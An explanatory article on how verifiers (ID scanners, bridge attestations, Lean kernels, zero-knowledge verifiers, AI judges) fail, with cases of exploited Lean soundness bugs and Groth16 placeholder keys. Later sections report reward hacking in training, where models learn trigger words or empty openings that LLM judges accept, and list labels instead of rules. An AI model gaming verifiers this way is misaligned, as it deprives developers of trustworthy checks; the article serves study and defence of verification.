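# How verification layers create vulnerabilities when verifiers are flawed or compromised

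## What a verification layer is and when it adds risk

A verification layer is a stage that checks claims before anyone acts on them. Security scanners examine software packages before users install them, auditors examine company accounts before investors read them, proof checkers examine mathematical arguments, and AI developers use one model to grade another's answers. In each case, people who can't or would rather not check a claim themselves rely on another party's judgement. This saves work and stops many false claims, but it also exposes everyone who relies on a verifier to its flaws and to anyone who takes control of it. In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, after the only verifier it consulted signed a forged message, according to LayerZero, the company that ran the verifier.

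### The parties and the verdict

When a customer hires a car, the clerk scans their driver's licence and a screen shows whether it passes. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a Louisiana company, IDScan.net, that sells this service to car rental firms, entertainment venues and cannabis shops. The customer is the claimant, the party who submits a claim and gains if it is accepted. The claim is that the licence is genuine and its holder is old enough, and the licence is the evidence. The scanning company is the verifier, the person, program, model or organisation that checks a claim and accepts or rejects it. Its answer is the verdict. The rental firm is the relying party, because it acts on the verdict instead of checking the claim.

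The *Glossary* of digital identity terms from NIST, the US standards institute, uses "claimant" only for a person whose identity is being verified. Here, the term also covers a factory reporting its emissions and an AI model submitting an answer for grading.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) uses much the same roles for computers that must prove their condition to one another, and describes two ways a verdict can reach the relying party. In the passport model, the claimant takes evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict and shows it wherever it is needed. In the background-check model, the relying party collects the evidence and forwards it to the verifier, as an employer does with a job applicant's history. The rental counter combines the two. The clerk forwards the licence for a background check, but the licence is already a verdict,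 which a state agency reached years earlier from other documents. A signed statement like this, which others check only by its signature, is called an attestation. If the agency made a mistake, a scanner that works perfectly will still accept the licence.

Birkholz and colleagues list three ways in which the passport route can fail: the evidence does not satisfy the verifier, the verdict does not satisfy the relying party, or nobody can reach the verifier. All three stop the transaction, so somebody notices. When the verifier approves something by mistake, the transaction goes ahead, and the approval looks the same to the relying party as a correct one.

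### False accepts, false rejects and soundness

A false accept is a false claim that the verifier approves, and a false reject is a true claim that it refuses. Researchers who work on AI training call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". The false-accept rate is the share of false claims, not of all claims, that the verifier approves.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with negligible probability. The exact definition comes from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful claimant tries to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines soundness as the requirement that the probability of acceptance stay below a fixed bound for every false claim and every possible claimant. The companion property,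 completeness, requires that for every true claim some claimant can convince the verifier with high probability.

One of their examples shows how a verifier can reach such a bound without being able to solve the problem itself. The claimant asserts that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, so that no relabelling turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the claimant which it was. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful claimant can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy could have come from either, so the claimant can only guess, with an even chance of being right. The chance of guessing correctly in all of 23 rounds is about one in 8.4 million, which is also the limit that Shu and colleagues set for the verifiers in their benchmark.

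The phrase "every possible claimant" is the most important part of this bound. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) contrasts this kind of bound with average performance, which developers usually use to judge AI graders. A grader that favours long answers may do well on average, but a claimant who knows about this preference can exploit it by writing long wrong answers. A false accept that a claimant can learn to trigger on purpose is an exploitable error, and average performance on ordinary claims gives little idea of how much damage it can do.

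### The trusted base and the attack surface

Even a proof of soundness holds only under certain conditions. In the network game, the verifier's choice must stay secret, because a claimant who can see it will answer correctly every time, making all 23 rounds worthless. The secrecy of that choice is part of the trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be reliable. The term comes from a narrower one in computer security. NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. A verification layer's trusted base must also include the people who hold the signing keys, the databases the verifier consults and the wording of the rules it applies.

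A system's attack surface is the set of points where an adversary can try to enter or influence it. NIST's definition also includes points where an attacker can extract data, which matters for identity checks. Each new verifier adds such points. A verifier is compromised when an adversary controls its code, inputs, keys or loyalties.

Relying parties mostly trust that this has not happened. Birkholz and colleagues state the assumption openly and offer a stronger arrangement in which the verifier first submits evidence about its own condition. Someone must then appraise that evidence and be trusted to do so correctly. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) attributes the KelpDAO theft to this kind of unexamined assumption, arguing that the code did what its programmers wrote it to do and that nobody had treated the single verifier as critical. The company sells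 formal verification and has an interest in this diagnosis, but LayerZero also reports that the receiving program accepted a valid attestation, as it was configured to do.

### When more false claims get through

Whether a verification layer helps depends on how the relying party checked claims before the layer existed. Suppose the relying party, checking alone, catches a share v of false claims and lets through the remaining 1 − v. With the layer, a false claim must pass the verifier and then whatever checking the relying party still does.

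Let c be the probability that the verifier is compromised and accepts everything. With probability 1 − c it is working normally and accepts a share f of false claims. A false claim therefore passes the verifier with probability c + (1 − c)f. The relying party now catches a share v′ of what arrives, and 1 − v′ gets past. The layer does harm when

(c + (1 − c)f)(1 − v′) > 1 − v.

The number of false claims cancels from the two sides, provided that claimants submit as many as before.

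If 50 of 1,000 claims are false and a relying party working alone catches 80% of the false ones, ten get through. If the relying party relaxes once an uncompromised verifier is added, and catches only 20% of the false claims that reach it, the result depends on f, the fraction of false claims the verifier passes. When f is 0.1, the verifier passes five and about four get through, fewer than the original ten. When f is 0.4, it passes 20 and 16 get through, which is worse than having no verifier. The break-even value of f is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

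The fall from 80% to 20% is an illustrative assumption, but some fall is plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-checkers given a language model's explanations worked faster but accepted answers that were convincingly wrong. If v′ equals v, the layer does no harm of this kind, because the left side of the inequality can never exceed the right, however bad the verifier is. If the verifier's overall chance of passing a false claim is below 1 − v, which is 0.2 in the example, the layer helps even when the relying party stops checking altogether. Above that threshold, whether the layer helps depends on how much the relying party still checks.

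Compromise enters the calculation in the same way. With f at 0.1, the layer becomes harmful once c, the chance of compromise, passes about 0.17, or one in six. That threshold averages two very different situations, since four false claims get through when the verifier is not compromised and 40 get through when it is. A thief who controls a verifier will also choose which false claims to submit. If each of those does ten times as much harm as an ordinary false claim, the break-even value of c drops to about 1.5%.

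Multiplying the two stages together assumes that they are independent, meaning that the false claims the verifier passes are no harder for the relying party to spot than those it stops. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), which calculates the share of invalid claims left after a round of cross-checking, also assumes conditional independence to simplify its result for several critics. The assumption is doubtful at a rental counter, since a forgery good enough to fool the scanner will probably fool the clerk too. One remedy is to measure v′ only on false claims that the verifier has approved. The result for unchanged vigilance doesn't depend on independence, because any claim that gets past both checks would have got past the relying party alone.

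The false-accept rate f can also change after someone measures it. In AI training experiments reported in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), certain verifier errors drove it close to 1.

### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Buyers of a verifier often see a single accuracy figure that combines both kinds of error. When most claims are true, that figure mainly reflects how the verifier handles true claims. The table uses the same 1,000 claims and the same relaxed relying party, and assumes that the relying party rejected no true claims when it worked alone.

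| Verifier | Accuracy | False claims that get through | True claims blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong on 10% of true and 10% of false claims | 90% | 4 | 95 |
| Wrong on 40% of false claims only | 98% | 16 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 95% | 40 | 0 |

Only the least accurate verifier reduces the number of false claims that get through. Real verifiers can have similarly uneven error rates. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that when AI models checked their own answers to questions about medical images, the odds of a checking error were about 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Such a model will look reliable on a test set of mostly correct answers.

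### Harm that the formula leaves out

The inequality does not include the last column of the table. The 90% verifier stops six more false claims than the relying party did alone, but it also blocks 95 true ones, or about 16 for each extra false claim stopped. That trade-off is worthwhile for stopping forged money transfers but not for stopping mislabelled parcels.

Stricter checking can make a verification layer more likely to reject true claims. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a person puts a series of small checks to a language model and rejects the claim as soon as one fails, so every added check gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the model always answers adequately and the person carries out each check correctly 99 times in 100, a true claim has at least about a 90% chance of passing ten checks and a 61% chance of passing fifty.

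Some layers also try to repair what they reject, which can damage correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) explains that, for AI agents that work through a task in steps, a checking loop helps only if it fixes more wrong steps than it breaks correct ones through false alarms. If 95% of steps are initially correct, even a loop that fixes every error does net harm when it breaks more than about 5.3% of the correct steps. The case for checking is still strong in long tasks, because ten dependent steps that are each 95% reliable all succeed only about 60% of the time.

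The data a verifier has to hold to do its work creates another risk. Unlike a clerk who glances at a licence, IDScan.net kept a copy of every scan by default, and customers on its cheapest plan could not change the setting, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026). An intruder had access to part of its cloud systems from 4 April to 2 September 2026, and scans of more than 153 million licences went on sale. Whittaker reported that the company itself counted at least 13 to 15 million stolen licences, with the investigation still open. The theft did not depend on the scanner accepting any false claim. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2025 hackers also obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord who had complied with its age checks, in what Discord called a breach of an outside service provider.

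Data stolen from one verifier could also raise f at all the others. The sample scan that KrebsOnSecurity examined included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show the covert security features that document readers look for. Experts warned that such images could serve as a template for forgeries designed to defeat automated checks.

### Points of failure

A verification layer can fail at six points:

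- Rules and code: a bug or a badly drawn rule raises f, and a claimant who finds it can use it repeatedly.
- Material read: the claimant often writes what the verifier examines, and can write it to mislead the verifier or take control of it.
- Access held: stored documents, passwords and permissions attract thieves who have no claim to pass.
- Evidence and keys: false evidence leads a working verifier to a false verdict, and a stolen signing key lets the thief issue verdicts directly.
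- Agreement among verifiers: a second opinion lowers f only if the verifiers make different mistakes and do not collude.
- Incentives: a verifier may earn more by approving, or earn the same without looking.

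## Errors in the verifier's own code and rules

A verifier that no outsider has compromised can still accept false claims because of its makers' mistakes. Its code may contain a bug, somebody may have forgotten to change a setting, or the statement it checks may differ from the one the relying party has in mind. The repair depends on the fault, since patching the code won't correct a wrong statement. Proof checkers and cryptographic verifiers are good systems for studying these faults because their designs come with mathematical arguments for soundness. When one of them accepts a false claim, the mistake is usually in the code, the settings or the statement being checked.

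### A gap in Lean's kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Lean, the one that AI developers favour, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type. A proof of "A and B", for example, is a pair whose first half has type A and whose second half has type B. Lean checks a proof by confirming that every part of the expression has the right type.

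Lean splits its work between a large front end and a much smaller kernel. The front end turns the user's text into a fully explicit expression, using search procedures called tactics to fill in steps. Users can reprogram almost all of the front end. The kernel checks the expression against fixed rules, whether a person, a tactic or an AI model found the proof. A faulty tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects the bad expression it produces. A fault in the kernel is more serious because it may let through a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows.

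On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who works on formally verified software, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the bug, according to a postmortem by Lean's developers, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

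The gap was in how the kernel handled inductive types. An inductive type lists the ways to build its members. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested when the new type appears inside another type, called the container, as in a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel replaces the container with an auxiliary type and checks that instead. Some containers have a "phantom" parameter, which does not appear in the contents of their members. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. Kumar's file used a phantom parameter to hold an expression that extracts a field from a value of the wrong structure, and derived False from it.

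The current nanoda checks that parameter and would have caught this. The version that accepted the file was about a week old and had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field, that version did not confirm that the expression named the right structure, so it accepted the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

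Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Version 4.32.2, a stable release with the fix, came out on 28 July, according to its release notes in the Lean Language Reference (*Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). Brossard (2026) wrongly stated in a security advisory of 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that no stable release had the fix yet.

Nobody could have exploited this gap by accident while writing an ordinary proof, because the front end also checks the phantom parameter and reports an error. An attacker has to write a malicious program that passes the bad definition directly to the kernel. The gap gives no reason to doubt other computer-checked proofs, but it matters to anyone who accepts proof files from strangers or from AI models trained with rewards for getting files accepted.

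For such files, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, exports the finished expressions as inert data, and compares them with a trusted copy of the theorem before the kernel checks them. This stops attacks that depend on running code alongside the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one such attack with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers fixed the fault on 22 July (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Comparator did not stop the Collatz trick, because the bad definition survives the export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists six confirmed or possible soundness faults, including these two. Two of the six affected people who used comparator without a second checker.

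### A placeholder that nobody replaced

Groth16 is a zero-knowledge proof system, which lets a claimant prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it. Privacy pools on blockchains use it to let customers deposit a fixed sum and later withdraw it to a different address. To withdraw, a customer proves that they made one of the deposits without showing which. The verifier is a short program on the blockchain that releases the money when a proof passes.

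A proof consists of three points on elliptic curves, A, B and C. The verifier accepts if

e(A, B) = e(α, β) · e(X, γ) · e(C, δ).

The constants α, β, γ and δ belong to the verifier's public key. The verifier computes the point X from the public part of the claim, such as who should receive the money. The function e, called a pairing, combines two points into one value and obeys the rule e(P, Q) · e(P′, Q) = e(P + P′, Q).

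The claimant chooses C, and X encodes the claim. As long as γ and δ are independent random values, the claimant has no practical way to choose a C that offsets X. If γ and δ are equal, the last two terms of the rule combine into e(X + C, γ). X can be computed from public information, so the claimant can pick a C that cancels it. The remaining condition, e(A, B) = e(α, β), does not depend on the claim, and anyone can meet it with the published constants, so anyone can produce a passing proof for any false claim.

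zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces two real cases to one skipped command. The popular toolkit snarkjs initially gives γ and δ the same placeholder value and expects developers to run a further step that randomises δ. Honest proofs pass either way, so ordinary use gives no hint that anyone left the step out.

Around 20 February 2026, somebody emptied a Veil Cash pool of 2.9 ether, about $5,000, by making 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether in a single transaction without having deposited anything. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that the person later returned the money, a security team rescued what was left in the other pools, and Veil Cash recovered everything. A few days later, the same fault cost FoomCash, a lottery on two blockchains, $2.26 million. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* reports that the security firm Decurity returned $1.84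 million, about 81%, and received a $100,000 fee. A researcher known as duha kept the other $320,000 under a public challenge in which FoomCash had promised the funds to anyone whose code could take them.

Accounts of the FoomCash case differ. zkSecurity, which counts duha as a member of its team, describes a rescue and puts the total at about $1.4 million. Rekt News reports that FoomCash first demanded 90% of duha's share back. Either way, the verifier did not contribute to the high recovery rate, because it would also have let a thief take the money.

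An audit of Veil Cash missed the fault because the verifier program was outside the agreed scope. zkSecurity admits that the same could have happened to its own clients, since auditors often don't see the deployment, and says it will now insist on reviewing deployment scripts. The fault is easy to find by comparing two constants. Dedaub, a security company, scanned for other verifiers with this fault and found none that held significant funds or had much recent activity. Some public code repositories still contain the fault, including a teaching version of a well-known privacy pool that 248 users have bookmarked.

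Settings also matter for the programs that compare an AI model's mathematical answers with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on almost half of these answers. Those errors are false rejects, but the audit also found that one chain of checks passed answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, a false accept that a claimant could trigger at will.

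### Correct checks of the wrong statement

A kernel certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers and found many statements whose meaning had changed in translation. Some left out a hypothesis or half of the question. Others went wrong because of Lean's conventions. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and dividing anything by zero gives zero, so a formula copied faithfully from a textbook can have a different meaning.

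In one problem, the translator meant to say that a sequence had no period shorter than N, but wrote a condition that Lean could immediately disprove. This made the hypotheses contradictory. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could "solve" the problem without addressing the intended question, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of the five collections, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Only 398 of these were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample. The rest are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the versions overlap, so neither figure is an error rate.

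For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand. The team included experienced Lean users and reviewed every statement in depth, but repeated audits with two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. Another seven translations were faithful, but the published theorem was false as written, usually because of a trivial omission. In one paper, the upper bound on a positive quantity contains the logarithm of a whole number ℓ, and the bound fails when ℓ is 1 because the logarithm is then zero.

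So 22% of the statements were still wrong after careful human review. The team corrected them before release, and nobody has found another error since. Most of the 50 were among the easiest theorems to express in Lean, and the error rate may well be higher for harder ones. FormalConjectures, a much larger collection focused on open problems, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026, when it held 3,604 statements. That is about 14% if each correction concerned a different statement.

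Some of these mistakes don't lead to false accepts. If a mistranslated theorem is false, provers will fail to prove it, and somebody may eventually ask why. If the mistake makes the theorem too easy, provers find a proof and the kernel accepts it, so no failure prompts anyone to check the translation.

Software tests have the same weakness in a cruder form. The relying party wants to know whether a program is correct, while the tests establish only that it gives the right results on certain inputs. Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements for sets of programming tasks that developers use to train or evaluate AI models:

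- Researchers who gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests saw measured success rates fall by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%.
- The original tests for MBPP accepted 15.3% of the sampled programs that a longer set rejected. On inspection, only about half of the programs in dispute turned out to be wrong.
- On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software, an automated attacker looked for wrong repairs that would pass. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying.

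The SWE-bench figure counts tasks for which at least one known-wrong repair passes, so it differs from the false-accept rates in the previous section. It is more relevant when the claimant can search for a repair that passes. Better tests are hard to write. When language models wrote replacements, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct repair, exchanging false accepts for false rejects.

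### Smaller kernels

Proof assistants have small kernels so that people have less code to trust. The Collatz bug fits this reasoning, since it arose in one of the most complicated things Lean's kernel does. But a kernel also relies on the software it runs on. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a counter in Lean's runtime system that could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The overflow corrupted data, and an attacker could extend this into a proof of False. The same release stopped using old versions of an arithmetic library that gave wrong results in rare cases.

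Users can enlarge the trusted base themselves with native_decide, an option that makes Lean accept the output of a compiled program instead of having the kernel work through the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploits a case where the two disagree. When the input was a request for a tiny slice of text at an enormous position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This disagreement was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, whereas a real formal proof took 13 million. The kernel was not at fault, and a relying party who read Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have seen the extra one.

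In other cases the proof never reaches the kernel. Before version 4.20.0, one Lean tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

A more ambitious fix is to prove the checker correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified checker that his company uses, and he released the fake disproof partly to publicise the company. Volunteers are working on a verified kernel for Lean, called lean4lean, but nested inductive types are among the last parts that have not yet been formalized.

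### Several implementations

An attacker who must fool two checkers needs a flaw in each, as the Collatz file did. In August 2026, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to derive False in Lean, found with the company's internal models. The release notes record how the other checkers handled these bugs, which shows how much protection a second checker gives.

| Fault in Lean's official checker | nanoda | lean4lean |
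|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameter not checked | Not shared, but an old version had another bug | Shared |
| Result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected the exploits | Rejects the public test |
| Malformed expression classed as "not a proposition" instead of rejected | Shared | Believed not to be shared |
| Overflowing counter corrupted memory | Not shared | Not reported |

nanoda had only one of the four faults in common with the official checker, so running both would have stopped most of these attacks, provided that both were up to date. lean4lean had the phantom-parameter gap because its developers had ported that part from the official code. For that feature it was a copy, not a second opinion.

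Programmers can also make the same mistake without sharing any code. Rekt News describes an investigation by the security firm OtterSec into six systems that prove a computer program ran correctly. In the interactive form of such a proof, the verifier sends a random challenge after the claimant has committed to certain values. The non-interactive form derives the challenge from a hash, or digital fingerprint, of those values. If the programmers leave a value out of the hash, the claimant can see the challenge first and then choose that value to suit it. All six teams had made this mistake, although another firm had described this type of bug in 2022. OtterSec blames academic papers, which describe the interactive form and don't specify what the hash must include. Each repair took one or two lines of code, and no money was lost.

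### Public tests and AI searches

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public set of valid and invalid proofs that anyone can use to test a checker. Its page *Checker "sonanoda"* reports that an experimental variant of nanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs it was tested on. A perfect score means only that the checker has none of the faults that people have already found and turned into tests.

The set is more useful for checking that old mistakes stay fixed. The arena turned the Collatz trick into a new test, and its page *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that 15 of 19 entries reject it. Version 4.28.0 of the official checker still accepts it, so anyone who relies on an old copy is still exposed.

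Developers increasingly use AI to find unknown faults. In March 2026, a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, another long-established proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. That was some evidence in Lean's favour, but the phantom-parameter gap already existed, since Brossard's advisory lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected. The search had tested only what one model could find, and within five months people working with newer models had found that gap and several others.

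Finding the bugs first helps only if users install the fixes before attackers can exploit them. After Selsam reported the comparison fault, an OpenAI agent built two exploits from it. Lean's developers have responded with patches and extra checks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the kernel now checks rules that it generates itself and used to accept unchecked.

Specialists disagree about whether people would notice a false proof that got past all these checks. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by AI models. Thomas is betting that reviewers will catch any such proof, because exploits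 tend to break easily. For example, Lean immediately reports an error if you write the bad Collatz definition back out as ordinary source code. Max doubts that reviewers will catch everything as models improve, and Thomas concedes that a small exploit inside a very large proof would be much harder to spot. The bet also covers proofs of a subtly wrong statement, a danger Thomas admits to having analysed only lightly.

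## AI training and selection against an imperfect verifier

When developers train an AI model on a verifier's results, the training can expose flaws in the verifier without anyone looking for them, whereas someone had to search for the gap in Lean's kernel. The model writes many thousands of answers, and training makes it more likely to write answers like those that passed. If one answer passes because of a flaw, the model can end up exploiting that flaw in most of its output. Developers who sample many answers and keep one that passes also select for answers that exploit flaws, though less strongly.

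### From a verdict to a changed model

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and use it mostly for mathematics and programming. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of a common version into four steps. First, the model writes several answers to the same problem. Second, a verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Third, the training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Fourth, it adjusts the model to make answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

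Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and the verifier accepts two. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the accepted answers are right, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts also gets +1.73. The model then writes more answers like it, and the verifier may accept those too. If the verifier accepts all eight, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

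Training of this kind can only strengthen what the model already produces. If the model never produces a correct answer to a hard problem, the verifier cannot reward one, but it may still reward a wrong answer.

### Errors that strike at random

Let a be the false-accept rate and b the false-reject rate, and assume for now that errors strike at random, so that an answer's chance of acceptance depends only on whether it is right. The verifier accepts right answers with probability 1 − b and wrong ones with probability a. The difference between the two is

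J = 1 − a − b.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect verifier gives wrong answers an average score of *a* and right answers an average of *a* + *J*. Subtracting the group average removes *a* and leaves the signal that a perfect verifier would have given, multiplied by *J*.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. If 20% of the model's answers are right, the average score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. A right answer scores 0.8 on average, which is 0.56 above the group average, and a wrong one scores 0.1, which is 0.14 below it. A perfect verifier would have given +0.8 and −0.2, so the imperfect verifier shrinks both signals to 70% of their correct size. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again but not the direction.

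When J is positive, the model should therefore still improve, but more slowly. When J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. When J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python programming problems and reversing some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training.

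| J | False-accept rate a | False-reject rate b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results follow the predicted order, and a slightly negative J destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. The two rows with J at 0.3 differ, though, because false accepts did more harm than false rejects.

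According to the theory, a positive J affects only the speed of learning, and the model eventually gets as good as it would have with a perfect verifier. The experiment stopped after two passes through the problems, too early to confirm this. In practice, developers have limited budgets, and many add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Under the equations in *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy with that penalty levels off at a value that depends on J, so extra training would not close the gap with a perfect verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed budget and such a penalty in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model.

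If developers know the error rates, they can correct for them. One of the two methods that Cai and colleagues propose replaces each score with (score − a)/J. In the example above, an accepted answer then gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Right answers average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier, but dividing by a small J also magnifies chance variation. The other method needs only b, which developers can estimate by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second, inexpensive model. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected training. Both methods assume random errors, and the survey found no test of either against errors that a model can exploit.

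### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Under the random-error assumption, rewording a wrong answer does not make it more likely to pass, but real verifiers often have blind spots that certain wording can exploit. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* deliberately added such blind spots to a verifier for long decimal sums, which a program can check exactly. The altered verifier also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The researchers still checked every answer exactly to see what the model was actually learning. The small model Qwen3-1.7B started at about 21% accuracy.

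| Verifier's planted error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The model's score fell 3.4 points when the verifier accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but 85 points when it accepted answers containing the word "python". Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a different effect because the model learned a whole way of answering along with each word. It opened with "Certainly" and then did mostly correct arithmetic, whereas with "python" it wrote computer code that it could not run and made up the output.

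The researchers could partly predict these outcomes by measuring how often a phrase appeared in the untrained model's answers and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. In runs with a larger model, OLMo3-7B, the phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of initial answers, mostly bad ones, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. "To the result" was about as common but appeared in good answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" appeared in bad answers but less than half as often as "reason step by". The model never came to use it widely, and accuracy reached 89%.

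The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet it produced a worse model. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it and training went almost normally, probably because a right answer then earned twice as much reward on average as a wrong one with the trigger. A model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python", so it never encountered the flaw.

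False rejects did less damage because a model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual, after a delay.

The researchers tried to fix this by alternating the faulty verifier with an exact one. Using the exact verifier on one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work, so it would still have the habit if developers later relied on the faulty verifier alone. The method also requires an exact verifier, and developers who can run one on half the steps have little need for the faulty one.

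Models also exploit accidental flaws in verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles in which the model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checks only the labels. On up to 74% of the hard puzzles, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule. A stricter verifier closed this loophole almost completely, though it was designed for that type of puzzle.

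### Judges that reward empty answers

Many developers use a language model as the verifier because it can recognise a right answer in an unexpected form. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that they discovered a serious flaw in this approach when one of their own training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these even though it had the correct answer for comparison. By the end, 94.26% of the outputs consisted of "Thought Process:", according to Gupta and Joshi.

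The team then gave a range of judges ten responses without content, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of problems. The last row shows a judge the team retrained to resist such responses.

| Judge | Average false-accept rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
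| Retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

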